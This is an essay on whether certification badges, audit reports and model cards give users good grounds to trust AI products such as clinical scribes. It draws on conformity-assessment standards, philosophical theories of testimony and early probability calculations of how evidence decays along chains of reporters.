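# Third-party attestation chains as grounds for trusting AI that users cannot verify

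## What an attestation chain is and why users depend on one

An attestation is a statement that someone has reviewed the evidence and found that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Examples include the safety mark on a kettle and an auditor's signed opinion on a company's accounts. An attestation chain is the series of people and bodies whose word connects the evidence about a system to the user who relies on it. Buyers increasingly depend on such formal procedures, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction written for the US standards agency NIST. AI vendors already display attestation badges on their websites, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

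### A clinic chooses a note-taker

The manager of a small clinic is choosing an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. One vendor's website shows a SOC 2 badge, a mark reading "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", a link to the underlying model's card, and the line "independently audited". This vendor is invented, but *The World's First ISO 42001-Certified AI Scribe* (Acallar, 2026) advertises a real scribe company, Heidi, with similar credentials: an ISO 42001 certificate, SOC 2 Type II and two further security certifications. Somebody saw evidence behind each of the four items on the invented vendor's website, but finding out who takes some work.

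The SOC 2 badge is the easiest to trace. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, lets a company show a SOC logo if it has received a SOC report from a licensed, independent accountant (*SOC Logos for Service Organizations*, 2026). The clinic's vendor might have a report like the one that the auditing firm Schellman wrote in October 2025 on OneTrust, a maker of privacy and compliance software. OneTrust's managers described their own system and asserted, to the best of their knowledge and belief, that its controls had worked for the twelve months to 30 September 2025. Schellman tested those controls and agreed. But OneTrust runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Schellman did not examine, and the opinion holds only if the cloud host's own controls worked as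 well. If the scribe vendor's report is similar, the people between the clinic manager and a server log are the engineers who run the server, the managers who described the engineers' work, the auditors who tested it, and whoever put the badge on the website. The cloud host's staff are on a separate branch of the chain.

Schellman also restricts who may use the report. Prospective customers qualify if they know enough about subjects including internal controls and their limits. Anyone else reads it at their own risk and "may not rely on this report". The vendor aims the badge at everybody, including the clinic manager, who may not know enough to be one of the report's intended readers.

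ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Auditors from a certification body saw the evidence for this mark, and a further body may have vouched for them. To follow it up, the manager needs at least the certifier's name, so that there is somebody to write to. Acallar does not give one for Heidi. Scribenote, which sells a scribe to veterinary practices, names Insight Assurance, which it describes as accredited. It also says that the certificate covers the management system behind two named products.

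The scribe vendor rents its language model from a large developer, so the model card comes from that developer. A model card describes a model, its tests and its limits. A system card does the same for a deployed system, which includes the model and the software and safeguards around it. The developer's own staff write these documents, although Brundage and colleagues note that system cards frequently cite outside findings too. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that such voluntary disclosures are unverified and so earn only limited trust. A more basic problem for the clinic is that the people who worked on the card may never have seen the scribe.

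A manager cannot trace the phrase "independently audited" to a particular audit, because the vendor gives no auditor, date or subject. The phrase may refer to the SOC 2 examination or the ISO audit, in which case a manager who treats it as a further reason for confidence is counting the same evidence twice.

### Why the manager cannot check directly

One obstacle is a lack of skill. Judging a vendor's security and judging a language model take different kinds of expertise, and even professional investors report being short of it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 27% felt they had in-house expertise on responsible AI practices and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Small clinics probably have no more expertise than these investors.

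Even an expert manager, as a customer, could not see the vendor's server settings or the developer's unpublished test results. Brundage and colleagues think many such details should stay confidential, partly because describing a system's safeguards can help people break them. They conclude that independent experts should see the private material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

The clinic could hire its own expert if the vendor agreed to provide access. But the examination would cost a three-doctor practice about as much as it would cost a hospital group, and every other customer would be paying for the same work again. Much of Brundage and colleagues' economic case for auditing is that one shared assessment spares each buyer from attempting its own.

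Some failures are too rare to notice. Suppose a scribe adds a drug that the patient never mentioned to one note in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* consultations is (1 − 0.001)^*n*, so a trial of 200 consultations has about an 82% chance of showing no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the clinic would have to check about 3,000 notes against what the patients said. At one error in ten thousand notes, it would have to check about 30,000. A leak of patient recordings might never show up in the notes.

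Some failures are more common, though. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved AI scribes from 20 vendors for clinicians to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the scribes' test results for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), and the news report *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* gives those results. Across two simulated consultations, all 20 scribes got something wrong or left something out. Nine hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details. A clinic could stage two such consultations in an afternoon, so the manager is better able to check for common errors than the argument so far suggests.

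The manager could not have found out in an afternoon how the approval came about. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the scribes were tested before they were recommended to doctors in 2024, so they went on the list despite evidence of errors. Eleven of the 20 vendors had not submitted the third-party reports or ISO 27001 security certification they were supposed to provide, and five had not submitted required threat or privacy assessments. Clinicians could read in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* that the agency had applied mandatory and scored criteria, including security requirements meant to ensure that vendors follow best practice. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), summarising the audit, reports that security, accuracy and bias carried limited weight in the scoring. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use scribes called the agency's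 reliance on vendors' unverified information the most significant finding, ahead of the hallucinations that made the headlines. That seems right, because a doctor can catch some hallucinations by reading the note but cannot tell from an approved list that the agency took a vendor's word about security.

So users depend on a chain whether or not it is any good. Their trust is warranted only if it rests on good grounds rather than being right by luck. Judging that requires knowing what each party in the chain has committed to doing.

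### The standard vocabulary

Certifiers and regulators share a set of terms set out in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements can be exact, such as "2 m ± 5 cm", or loose, such as "safe"; both examples come from *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from the European standards committee, CEN. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the demonstration has succeeded. ISO/IEC add that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

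A supplier that assesses its own product is carrying out a first-party assessment. So is an outside consultant who acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control, for instance by conducting its internal audits. If the scribe vendor uses "independently audited" to mean an audit by such a consultant, that audit was also first-party.

Second-party work comes from people or organisations with a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC's examples include purchasers, consumer groups and centralised government procurement organisations, so Supply Ontario is a second party. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product.

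ISO/IEC define an audit as a process of gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far something meets requirements fixed beforehand. An audit can find that the requirements are largely unmet, so a vendor that failed one can still truthfully write "audited" on its website. Writers on AI sometimes use the word for something more demanding. Brundage and colleagues, for example, reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information. The ISO/IEC definition requires no particular depth of access, and a clinic manager who reads only the word "audited" can't tell which sense the vendor meant.

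Certification is third-party attestation about a product, a process, a person or a management system. (A supplier's attestation about its own product is called a declaration.) Accreditation is third-party attestation that an assessor, meaning here any outside body that audits, tests, evaluates or certifies, is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. The accreditation body does not examine the AI product itself. Under CEN's guidance, every accreditation has its own scope, a list of the activities for which the assessor has shown its competence, so an accredited assessor may not be accredited for AI management systems.

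The scope of an attestation is the range or characteristics of the things it covers. For the clinic, that means which system and version it covers, which property, over what period and for what use. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element is not enough for confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

Surveillance here means systematically repeating assessment activities so that a certificate stays valid after it is issued.

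### From requirement to mark

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide for designers of certification schemes, sets out the order of the work. The scribe vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can illustrate that order.

In the first stage, selection, the certifier uses the requirements, a description of what is being assessed and the scheme's sampling rules to produce a plan and a sample, such as two offices and forty records of software changes. In the next stage, determination, the auditors follow the plan, read the sampled records and interview staff. They then produce findings, which may include gaps. When the work consists of testing or inspection, ISO/IEC state explicitly that the results apply only to the items examined.

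Review and decision follow. The reviewer examines the findings and an account of how the auditors got them, then considers whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient and whether the auditors followed the method. The decision is a yes or a no. ISO/IEC call this decision "the defining activity of conformity assessment" and allow the same person to review and decide.

If the assessment finds that the requirements are met, the attestation is issued as a certificate, a mark, a label or an entry in a public database. It can cover the entire object even though the assessors examined only samples. For example, auditors who read forty change records may certify a vendor's whole management system. This is not improper, since nobody can read everything, but the auditors are inferring the state of the whole from a part, and a mark on a website doesn't show how large that part was.

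Two vendors' scribes with the same mark may also have had quite different examinations. ISO/IEC warn that individual assessments under the same scheme can differ significantly when the scheme lets assessors choose the activities.

During surveillance, the certifier reviews the existing certificate and new evidence about the vendor, then leaves the certificate in force, suspends it or withdraws it. Acallar describes a three-year certification cycle for Heidi, with regular external audits. Other statements expire or, like Schellman's opinion on OneTrust, cover a fixed period in the past. In that opinion, Schellman warns against applying its conclusions to the future, because conditions change and controls can become inadequate.

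The diagram below shows the chain behind the clinic's ISO/IEC 42001 mark. In the chain behind the SOC 2 badge, an accounting firm replaces the assessor, and the authority that licenses accountants replaces the accreditation body. The model card has a shorter chain, from the developer's tests to the developer's document to the user, and it may include no assessor.

```
REQUIREMENT
the standard: ISO/IEC 42001
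      |
      v
EVIDENCE
the vendor's records, staff interviews
      |
      v
ASSESSOR  <-----------  BODY THAT VOUCHES
the certification       FOR THE ASSESSOR
body's auditors         the accreditation body
      |
      v
MARK OR REPORT
certificate, then a mark on the vendor's website
      |
      v
USER
the clinic manager
```

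## How another's word can justify trust

The clinic manager has a mark on a website and no independent evidence that the scribe is any good. Philosophers discuss such cases as testimony, meaning any belief or knowledge that people get from what others tell them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when it works. They have mostly thought about friends, strangers and witnesses. An organisation issues a certificate, usually for a fee, for readers its staff will never meet, so the theories need some adapting to fit it.

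### Whether the hearer needs reasons

David Hume held that people believe witnesses only because they are "accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. His successors, the reductionists, think that testimony has no authority of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification, such as news that the witness was drunk. Further information can defeat it in turn, such as evidence that the news came from the witness's rival.

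Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect it. Checking Alice's word means asking Bill, checking Bill's means asking Carly, and nobody has time to confirm much history or medicine for themselves. Elizabeth Fricker's more modest local reductionism requires the hearer to have reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion, as someone might after years of finding a friend's reports accurate.

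Even the local version is strict. A traveller in a foreign country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel knows almost nothing about them, yet seems justified in believing the answer. The clinic manager is worse off than the traveller, who will soon find out whether the directions were right. Nearly everything the manager could learn about a certification body, even whether it employs auditors, depends on someone's word.

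Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, hold that hearers have a presumptive right to believe what they are told. In Tyler Burge's version, which Hinchman quotes in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), a person may accept what a speaker intelligibly presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. People rely on their eyes and memories in the same way, without first proving them reliable.

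The usual objection is that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook but, intuitively, should not believe it. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar certification mark is not in a much better position.

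On Lackey's own view, the hearer needs some reasons that do not come from testimony, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The speaker must in fact be reliable, but does not have to believe what they say. In one of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks tells a class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils come to know it although the teacher does not believe it. This is relevant to certificates because the employee who uploads a badge may have no opinion about the controls behind it.

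An organisation can also publish a claim that none of its members believed beforehand. The Stanford entry describes a United Nations commission whose members each studied different regions. Its report made a combined claim about North, Central and South America, and no member had grounds for all of it until the report came out. A certifier can work the same way, with one auditor reading change records and another interviewing staff. Philosophers disagree over whether the group itself testifies in such cases or only individuals do. The clinic manager can leave that question open and ask how reliable the published statement is.

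### Whose word the user has

In the assurance view, the relationship between speaker and hearer matters most. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a speaker who openly tells somebody something assumes responsibility for its truth, and thereby gives the hearer a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A hearer who accepts can be entitled to the belief without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Someone who overhears gets no invitation, and has to reason from what they know about the speaker.

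Hinchman adds two conditions that defeat the entitlement. Trust is unreasonable if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of this that the hearer ought to have, even if the hearer has been too lazy to look for it.

If the auditor behind a vendor's SOC 2 badge restricts who may rely on its report, as Schellman did for OneTrust, a manager outside the intended readership only overhears the auditor. Only the vendor has addressed the manager, by displaying the badge. Hinchman compares public notices that reach the wrong people to party invitations that are posted for one block but draw strangers from others. The host can reasonably say that the strangers were not invited, but has to take responsibility for leading them to think they were.

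Lackey doubts that being addressed makes any difference to what a hearer should believe. Suppose Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl eavesdrops. If Earl knows as much about Ben as Kate does, his belief seems just as well supported as hers. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, defends the assurance view but concedes that an assurance cannot supply the hearer's grounds for trusting the speaker. She thinks it adds a further reason once the hearer already has those grounds. A dentist who starts the drill and then assures the patient of being qualified makes matters worse. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that an assurance is also evidence, of a distinctive kind.

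The critics seem right about belief. An auditor who accepts responsibility to a reader has more to lose by being wrong, which gives the reader a reason to believe the auditor, but it gives the same reason to an eavesdropper who knows about the arrangement. The assurance view helps with complaints. If the controls turn out not to have worked, it matters a great deal to the manager whether the auditor or only the vendor had given its word.

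### Experts whose reasons the hearer cannot assess

The manager's lack of skill still has to be addressed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind an expert's claim and perhaps never could. The layperson cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not understand it. Hardwig argues that the layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim, because the layperson can find out that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. If that were not enough to make the layperson's belief rational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

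Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

B can check on A by asking another expert, C, whether A's grounds for the claim are sound. B then relies on C's judgement, and Hardwig points out that this has only "extended and refined" B's dependence. However long the chain, someone at the end must have the evidence. Hardwig also maintains that B's reasons are not themselves evidence for the claim. This is disputable, but he notes that most of his argument requires only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

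The clinic manager can therefore look for someone in the chain who has evidence for the specific claim. Auditors who read forty change records and interviewed the staff have evidence that the vendor runs an orderly AI management system. But they may never have compared the scribe's notes with a consultation, so there may be nobody in the chain, however eminent, with evidence that the notes are accurate.

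Hardwig thinks a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer, even when an objection still seems good to the layperson. He makes an exception when the layperson's reason for refusing is that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves, but a user who cannot test anything has to consider the assessor's motives.

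### The argument from certificate to trust

A user who goes from a mark to trust in a product is relying on something like this argument:

1. The mark is genuine.
2. The issuer would not have issued it unless the product met the requirement.
3. Meeting the requirement bears on the user's purpose.
4. The user has no undefeated reason for doubt.

So the user may trust the product for that purpose.

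The second premise is about the issuer as well as the product. A certifier that passes everybody will pass some good products, but the premise is false even for those. No real issuer satisfies the premise perfectly. An assessment's false pass rate, the share of unfit systems it passes, measures the shortfall.

For premise 1, a reductionist would have the manager look up the certificate in the issuer's public register. The register is also testimony, so the manager needs reasons to trust it too. A non-reductionist would let the manager accept the mark unless something looked wrong, such as a misspelt name. Lackey would want some reason for accepting it, and would add that a forged mark is not a reliable source, however careful the manager has been. On the assurance view, if the mark is forged, the issuer has told the manager nothing.

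The theories differ most over the second premise, and some of their defenders would dispute how the argument is laid out. Reductionists hold that the user must have grounds to believe the premise, and that these grounds must concern this issuer and this kind of product. An example would be the issuer's record of refusing certificates to vendors who later turned out to have problems. Non-reductionists do not think the user has to reason through the premise at all. Hinchman compares remembering what one had for breakfast. Memory has to be reliable for the belief to be warranted, but nobody needs to use that reliability as a premise to conclude that they had cereal. For Hinchman, then, the second premise states a condition the issuer must meet, and the user need not have thought about it. Lackey requires both that the issuer be reliable and that the user have modest grounds for relying on it.

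The right to accept what others say does little to justify Premise 3, because often nobody has stated it. A certifier states that a management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, but not that this bears on whether a scribe invents drugs. The manager has to work that out or find somebody competent to ask, in which case the theories apply again to the new speaker. Non-reductionism makes the first two premises easy to justify, but the third remains as hard to justify as it is under reductionism.

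**Premise 4.** All the theories have some version of this condition, but they differ over how much the user must look for problems. Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require hearers to stay alert to signs of trouble. Hinchman's rule goes further by also counting evidence that the hearer ought to have. The Auditor General of Ontario's findings about missing security documents are public, so under this rule they are a problem for an Ontario clinic that relies on Supply Ontario's list for security, even if nobody there has read them. It is harder to say how much a busy three-doctor practice ought to have read, and Hinchman allows that people are not responsible for every gap in their evidence.

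### Whether default trust covers a paid institution

The strongest case for trusting by default comes from ordinary conversation. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), holds that under normal conditions it is correct to accept an assertion unless the hearer has special reasons to object. It supports this default rule on the grounds that, in everyday speech, lying is more trouble than honesty, speakers seldom gain from it, and people who are caught lose their reputation.

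The entry first works out the rule for a set of core cases, such as asking a stranger for directions. These cases leave out speakers under professional or institutional demands for accuracy, in order to isolate what ordinary conversation contributes. This doesn't imply that institutions deserve less trust, and professional demands could well give a hearer extra grounds for trust. But the core cases also assume little or no motive to deceive, and a certifier whose customer wants a certificate has at least some motive to be generous. According to the entry, a self-serving assertion gives hearers special reason for doubt.

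*What is Transmission?* (Greco, 2015) distinguishes speakers who can pass on knowledge to a hearer who simply believes them from speakers who cannot. The first group includes a doctor who reports a test result, an accountant who explains a change in the tax laws and a city clerk who says where to leave plastic bottles. The second includes a used-car salesman who says a car has never been in an accident, even when he knows this is true, and a job applicant who claims relevant experience. Their hearers have to check the claims themselves. Payment alone does not explain the difference, since accountants also charge for their work. The difference seems to be that the accountant in Greco's example works for the listener, while the salesman and the applicant want something that depends on being believed.

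A vendor that writes "independently audited" on its own website is in the same position as the job applicant, so the phrase gives the manager no default reason to trust it. The certifier is a mixed case, like an accountant whom the seller hires to reassure the buyer. Its fee gives it a reason to favor the vendor, but the risk to its reputation gives it a reason to be accurate if anyone is likely to catch a bad certificate. A sensible rule here, close to Lackey's, is that the user needs some positive reason to think that issuing bad certificates would harm this issuer. That reason need not be strong, but the fact that the issuer is an institution is not enough.

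### Trust and reliance

The word "trust" covers two attitudes that philosophers prefer to distinguish. Annette Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed his neighbours but not betrayed them, because they only relied on him. Baier thought that trusting someone also means depending on their goodwill.

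Richard Holton found counterexamples to Baier's account of trust as reliance on goodwill. One estranged partner can trust the other with their children even when hardly any goodwill is left between them, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Miranda Fricker therefore amends the account so that someone who trusts a babysitter counts on the sitter's skill and suitable motives, such as caring about the children.

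Fricker also distinguishes trust that the other party has accepted from trust they may know nothing about. If a neighbour agrees to feed someone's cat and lets it starve, she betrays the owner. She also lets down the owner's friend, who thought she could be trusted, but she had promised the friend nothing. A clinic manager who trusts a certifier without having dealt with it is in the friend's position.

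It is unclear whether anyone can trust a certification body in this sense or only rely on it. Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on commitment, according to Lewendon-Evans's review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*. But in *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017), she argues that the distinction between trustworthiness and mere reliability does not have the same significance for groups as for individuals. Bennett replies in *Trusting groups* (2023) that a commitment account can also make sense of trust in groups.

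The decision to buy depends on reliability, and Hawley's scepticism does it no harm. The distinction is still worth keeping because motives help to predict behaviour. A certifier that is accurate only while a regulator watches may so far have the same record as one that cares about accuracy, but a worse record later. The distinction also helps to separate the product from the people who built and checked it. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. On those definitions, a scribe that displays the words "my notes are accurate" has not given anyone its word. The manager relies on the scribe, and any trust in the fuller sense is trust in the people behind it.

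In *A Question of Trust* (2002), Onora O'Neill objects to treating more trust as a goal in itself. She argues that people need to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest, so they need ways to tell which is which. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about machines. It describes trust in AI as a belief that a system will keep to a particular contract, held by someone who stands to lose if it does not. The contract might be that a scribe records only what people said. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, this can be tested by making the system worse at keeping the contract and seeing whether people trust it less.

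This account fits attestation chains well, because a chain is supposed to be such a causal link. But a causal link to the system's trustworthiness is not enough, because warranted trust must also rest on good grounds. Suppose a vendor's scribe works well and therefore sells well, and the vendor spends the profits on an impressive badge from a certifier that inspects nothing. If the scribe had been bad, the vendor would have gone out of business and nobody would have seen a badge. The scribe's quality therefore causes the manager's trust, and the case would probably pass the test, but the manager's reason for trusting the scribe, that somebody checked it, is false.

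*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that public trust in AI depends on institutions that visibly hold it to account. Most people will never read a model's documentation, and Knowles and Richards do not think they need to. They think documentation should serve the auditors and regulators who hold AI to account. This is a plausible account of where trust comes from, and it spares clinic managers reading they could not realistically do, but it does not show that the trust is deserved. Supply Ontario looked like such an institution to the clinicians who bought from its list, yet it had accepted vendors' word about security. Confidence in a regulator is also confidence about AI in general, which does not tell a manager which scribe to choose.

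### Three test cases

In each of the following cases, the scribe works well and the manager has seen no reason to doubt it. The manager ends up with a true belief, and the question is whether it is any better than a lucky guess.

**A true certificate from a corrupt issuer.** A certifier sells certificates without inspecting anything, and one of its customers happens to meet the standard. The mark is genuine and its claim is true, but the second premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a parallel example from Goldberg. Wilma knows that Fred is a highly reliable speaker. Fred invents a story that Barney has been at a conference all day, and by coincidence Barney has. Wilma does nothing wrong in believing him, but she does not seem to know where Barney was.

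A reductionist can say that a manager who had good evidence of the certifier's honesty held a justified true belief that still wasn't knowledge. Simple non-reductionism gives the same verdict without requiring that evidence. Lackey would deny that the belief was justified at all, because the certifier was unreliable, and Hinchman's first defeating condition supports the same conclusion. These views disagree about whether the belief was justified, but on all of them the trust is unwarranted in the sense that matters here, because the certifier would have certified a bad scribe just as readily.

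This time the product is sound but its certificate is forged. The certifier is excellent but has never heard of the vendor, so the first premise fails. Hinchman discusses a hearer who mishears "Pass me a spoon" as "It's noon". Even if it is noon and trusting the speaker is reasonable, the hearer cannot take her word for it, because she never said it. Likewise, the manager has only the forger's word, not the certifier's. Lackey's theory and Hinchman's both count against the manager's belief. Reductionists may excuse a manager who had good reason to think the mark genuine, but they cannot call the resulting belief knowledge.

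Suppose instead that the vendor does hold a valid certificate, and an employee who cannot find the file mocks up a copy. The document is fake, but the certifier's decision still explains why the website carries the right name and standard, so the manager's trust now has roughly the connection it needs. The first premise should therefore require a link back to the issuer's decision rather than an authentic document, which is only the usual sign of that link.

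**A sound certificate that the user misreads.** The certifier is honest and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is real. The manager takes it to mean that someone has tested the notes for accuracy. Nobody has, although the notes are accurate. The first two premises hold and the third fails. No theory of testimony entitles the manager to believe something the certifier never said, so at first sight the mistake is entirely the manager's.

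Lackey's definition of testimony complicates this. She counts an act of communication as testimony from the hearer's side if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. If a vendor prints the mark beside a picture of a perfect clinical note, the manager may reasonably take it to mean that the notes have passed a test. The vendor has then in effect testified that they have, and testified unreliably. The manager's trust is still right by luck, but the blame now falls on the vendor, much as it does on the careless host in Hinchman's example.

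### Who vouches for the voucher

The second premise can lead to a regress. If the manager believes the certifier because an accreditation body vouches for it, the manager needs a reason to believe the accreditation body. A third organisation could vouch for that one, and so on. In practice institutions stop this by, among other things, having accreditation bodies assess one another, but this can reassure only someone who already believes some of them. Coady's problem about Alice, Bill and Carly is the same.

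Hardwig's requirement that somebody have the evidence does not solve the regress, which runs through people's credentials, where Hardwig offers the layperson only further experts. The requirement applies to the chain from the certificate down to the vendor's records, which does come to an end.

Non-reductionists reply that a hearer can be justified in believing a speaker without anyone vouching for that speaker, so the regress never starts. If a doubt comes up, the hearer only has to resolve that doubt. The drawback is that a sham accreditation body with a respectable website initially gets the same trust as a real one. The assurance view does little better, since Miranda Fricker's dentist example shows how little a doubted speaker gains by giving further assurances.

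For Lackey, the certifier has to be reliable, but nobody has to certify that it is. This ends the regress, but it doesn't help the manager tell whether a certifier is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection with a driver who hears from two people. Rebecca, who is reliable, says that traffic is bad on one road. Umar, who is not, says that another road is clear. The driver has no reason to prefer either of them, so it seems strange to say that the driver may believe Rebecca but not Umar. A reliable and an unreliable accreditation body that look alike to the clinic would raise the same difficulty. The best answer is probably that a manager who believes both bodies is equally reasonable each time, but only the belief based on the reliable body's word has the connection to the truth that makes trust warranted.

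For reductionists, the chain of attestations has to end in something the user knows without taking anyone's word. Years of using certified kettles without a shock would count, although they are weak evidence about AI management systems. Alvin Goldman's five sources of evidence for choosing between experts include their track records, which a layperson can sometimes check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry gives the example of gossip columnists, who would probably not keep their jobs if the easily verified parts of their columns were mostly wrong.

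The same holds for an issuer that vouches for several things, some of which a user can check. With Supply Ontario's list, for example, a clinic can test an approved scribe's accuracy but not its vendor's security. If several approved scribes record patients' drugs incorrectly, the clinic has a reason, without relying on anyone's testimony, to doubt what the list implies about security.

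## How much evidence survives a chain of attestations

Even if the clinic manager has decent reason to believe everyone in the chain, each of them will sometimes be wrong, and the manager sees only the badge at the end. How strongly that badge supports the belief that the scribe is fit for use is a question about probability, and writers on testimony have argued over it since the seventeenth century.

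### Copies of copies

English courts in John Locke's day accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of the copy, however credible its witnesses. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke called this rule sensible and argued that all testimony gets weaker with each remove from the original. He was annoyed by people who thought an opinion gained force as more of them repeated it. He wrote that "no probability can rise higher than its first original," so a claim with only one witness is no more credible than that witness, even if hundreds of later writers cite it.

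Nine years later, George Hooper put numbers on this in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), an anonymous paper for the Royal Society. He measured a report's credibility by what the hearer would pay to insure against its being false. Someone who hears of a gift of £1,200 and would pay up to a sixth of it for insurance has five sixths of certainty. If an equally credible person passes the report on, the next hearer has five sixths of that, or 25/36. Hooper noticed that certainty shrinks with each reporter just as the present value of a debt shrinks with the delay in paying it. About half the certainty is left after twelve reporters if each preserves 100/106 of it, equivalent to 6% interest, or after seventy if each preserves 100/101.

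The mathematician John Craig used a decay of this kind to date the Second Coming. According to Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Craig assumed that Christ would return before the evidence for the Gospels ran out. In "Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies", a chapter of his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace gives Craig's answer as 1,454 years after Craig wrote, and calls the analysis faulty.

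David Hume took up the problem in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He conceded that if every link is merely probable, any history must eventually lose all its force. Yet nobody expects future generations to doubt that Julius Caesar existed. Hume answered that the links between Caesar and a modern reader, though innumerable, are all of one kind because they depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so "after we know one we know all of them."

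Hume's point was partly psychological. The mind moves easily along similar steps, so the belief stays lively. That doesn't show the belief is true, but a related argument gives better grounds for it. If one trade does all the copying, a reader's doubts about the separate editions are mostly a single doubt about the trade. Suppose there is a 90% chance that printers are almost perfectly careful. After a hundred editions, the text still has about a 90% chance of being right. If each edition instead carried an independent 10% risk of error, that chance would be close to zero.

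Hume's reply covers only the parts of an attestation chain that consist of copying, since the hundredth copy of a PDF certificate is as good as the first. The engineers, managers, auditors and web designers behind the clinic's badge do different jobs, and each job adds its own doubt. Hume himself thought that belief could not survive a long chain of dissimilar parts. Evidence is more likely to be lost where somebody has to exercise judgement, for instance in deciding whether forty change records show an orderly system or whether an expired badge should come down.

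### What multiplication leaves out

Laplace worked out when Hooper's multiplication is correct. In his example, someone draws one ticket from an urn of *n* tickets and tells a second person the number, who tells a third, and so on. Each witness passes on the number faithfully with some probability *p*, and otherwise names one of the other tickets at random. After *r* witnesses, as Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), showed, the probability that the reported ticket is the one drawn is

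```
1     n - 1     n·p1 - 1           n·pr - 1
-  +  -----  ×  --------  × ... ×  --------
n       n        n - 1              n - 1
```

With infinitely many tickets this becomes Hooper's plain product. With two tickets, which is the case for a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, each witness contributes a factor of 2*p* − 1:

```
1/2  +  1/2 × (2·p1 - 1) × ... × (2·pr - 1)
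```

Twelve reporters, each with a reliability of 100/106, then leave a probability of about 0.62 that the final report is true, compared with Hooper's figure of about a half. The probability is higher because errors can cancel. When only two reports are possible, a witness who garbles a false one accidentally restores the truth.

Hooper was right that losses compound, and they can do so quickly. But his product falls towards zero as the chain grows, which would make a long enough rumour evidence against its own claim. Laplace's formula falls only to 1/*n*, the prior probability, so a worthless chain leaves hearers with the same probability they had before anybody spoke.

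Hooper also rated each witness's reliability with a single number, which leaves out whether the witness has a reason to favour a particular answer. For attestations, this is the more serious omission. Laplace imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and announces that number 79 has been drawn from an urn holding a thousand numbers. If the witness has no reason to favour 79, the announcement is 90% likely to be true, because a liar would probably have named some other number. If the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 7.5%, although the witness lies no more often than before.

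A vendor also has a financial interest in reporting that its product passed. Each link therefore needs two figures, one for how often it reports a pass when the product passed and one for how often it reports a pass when the product failed.

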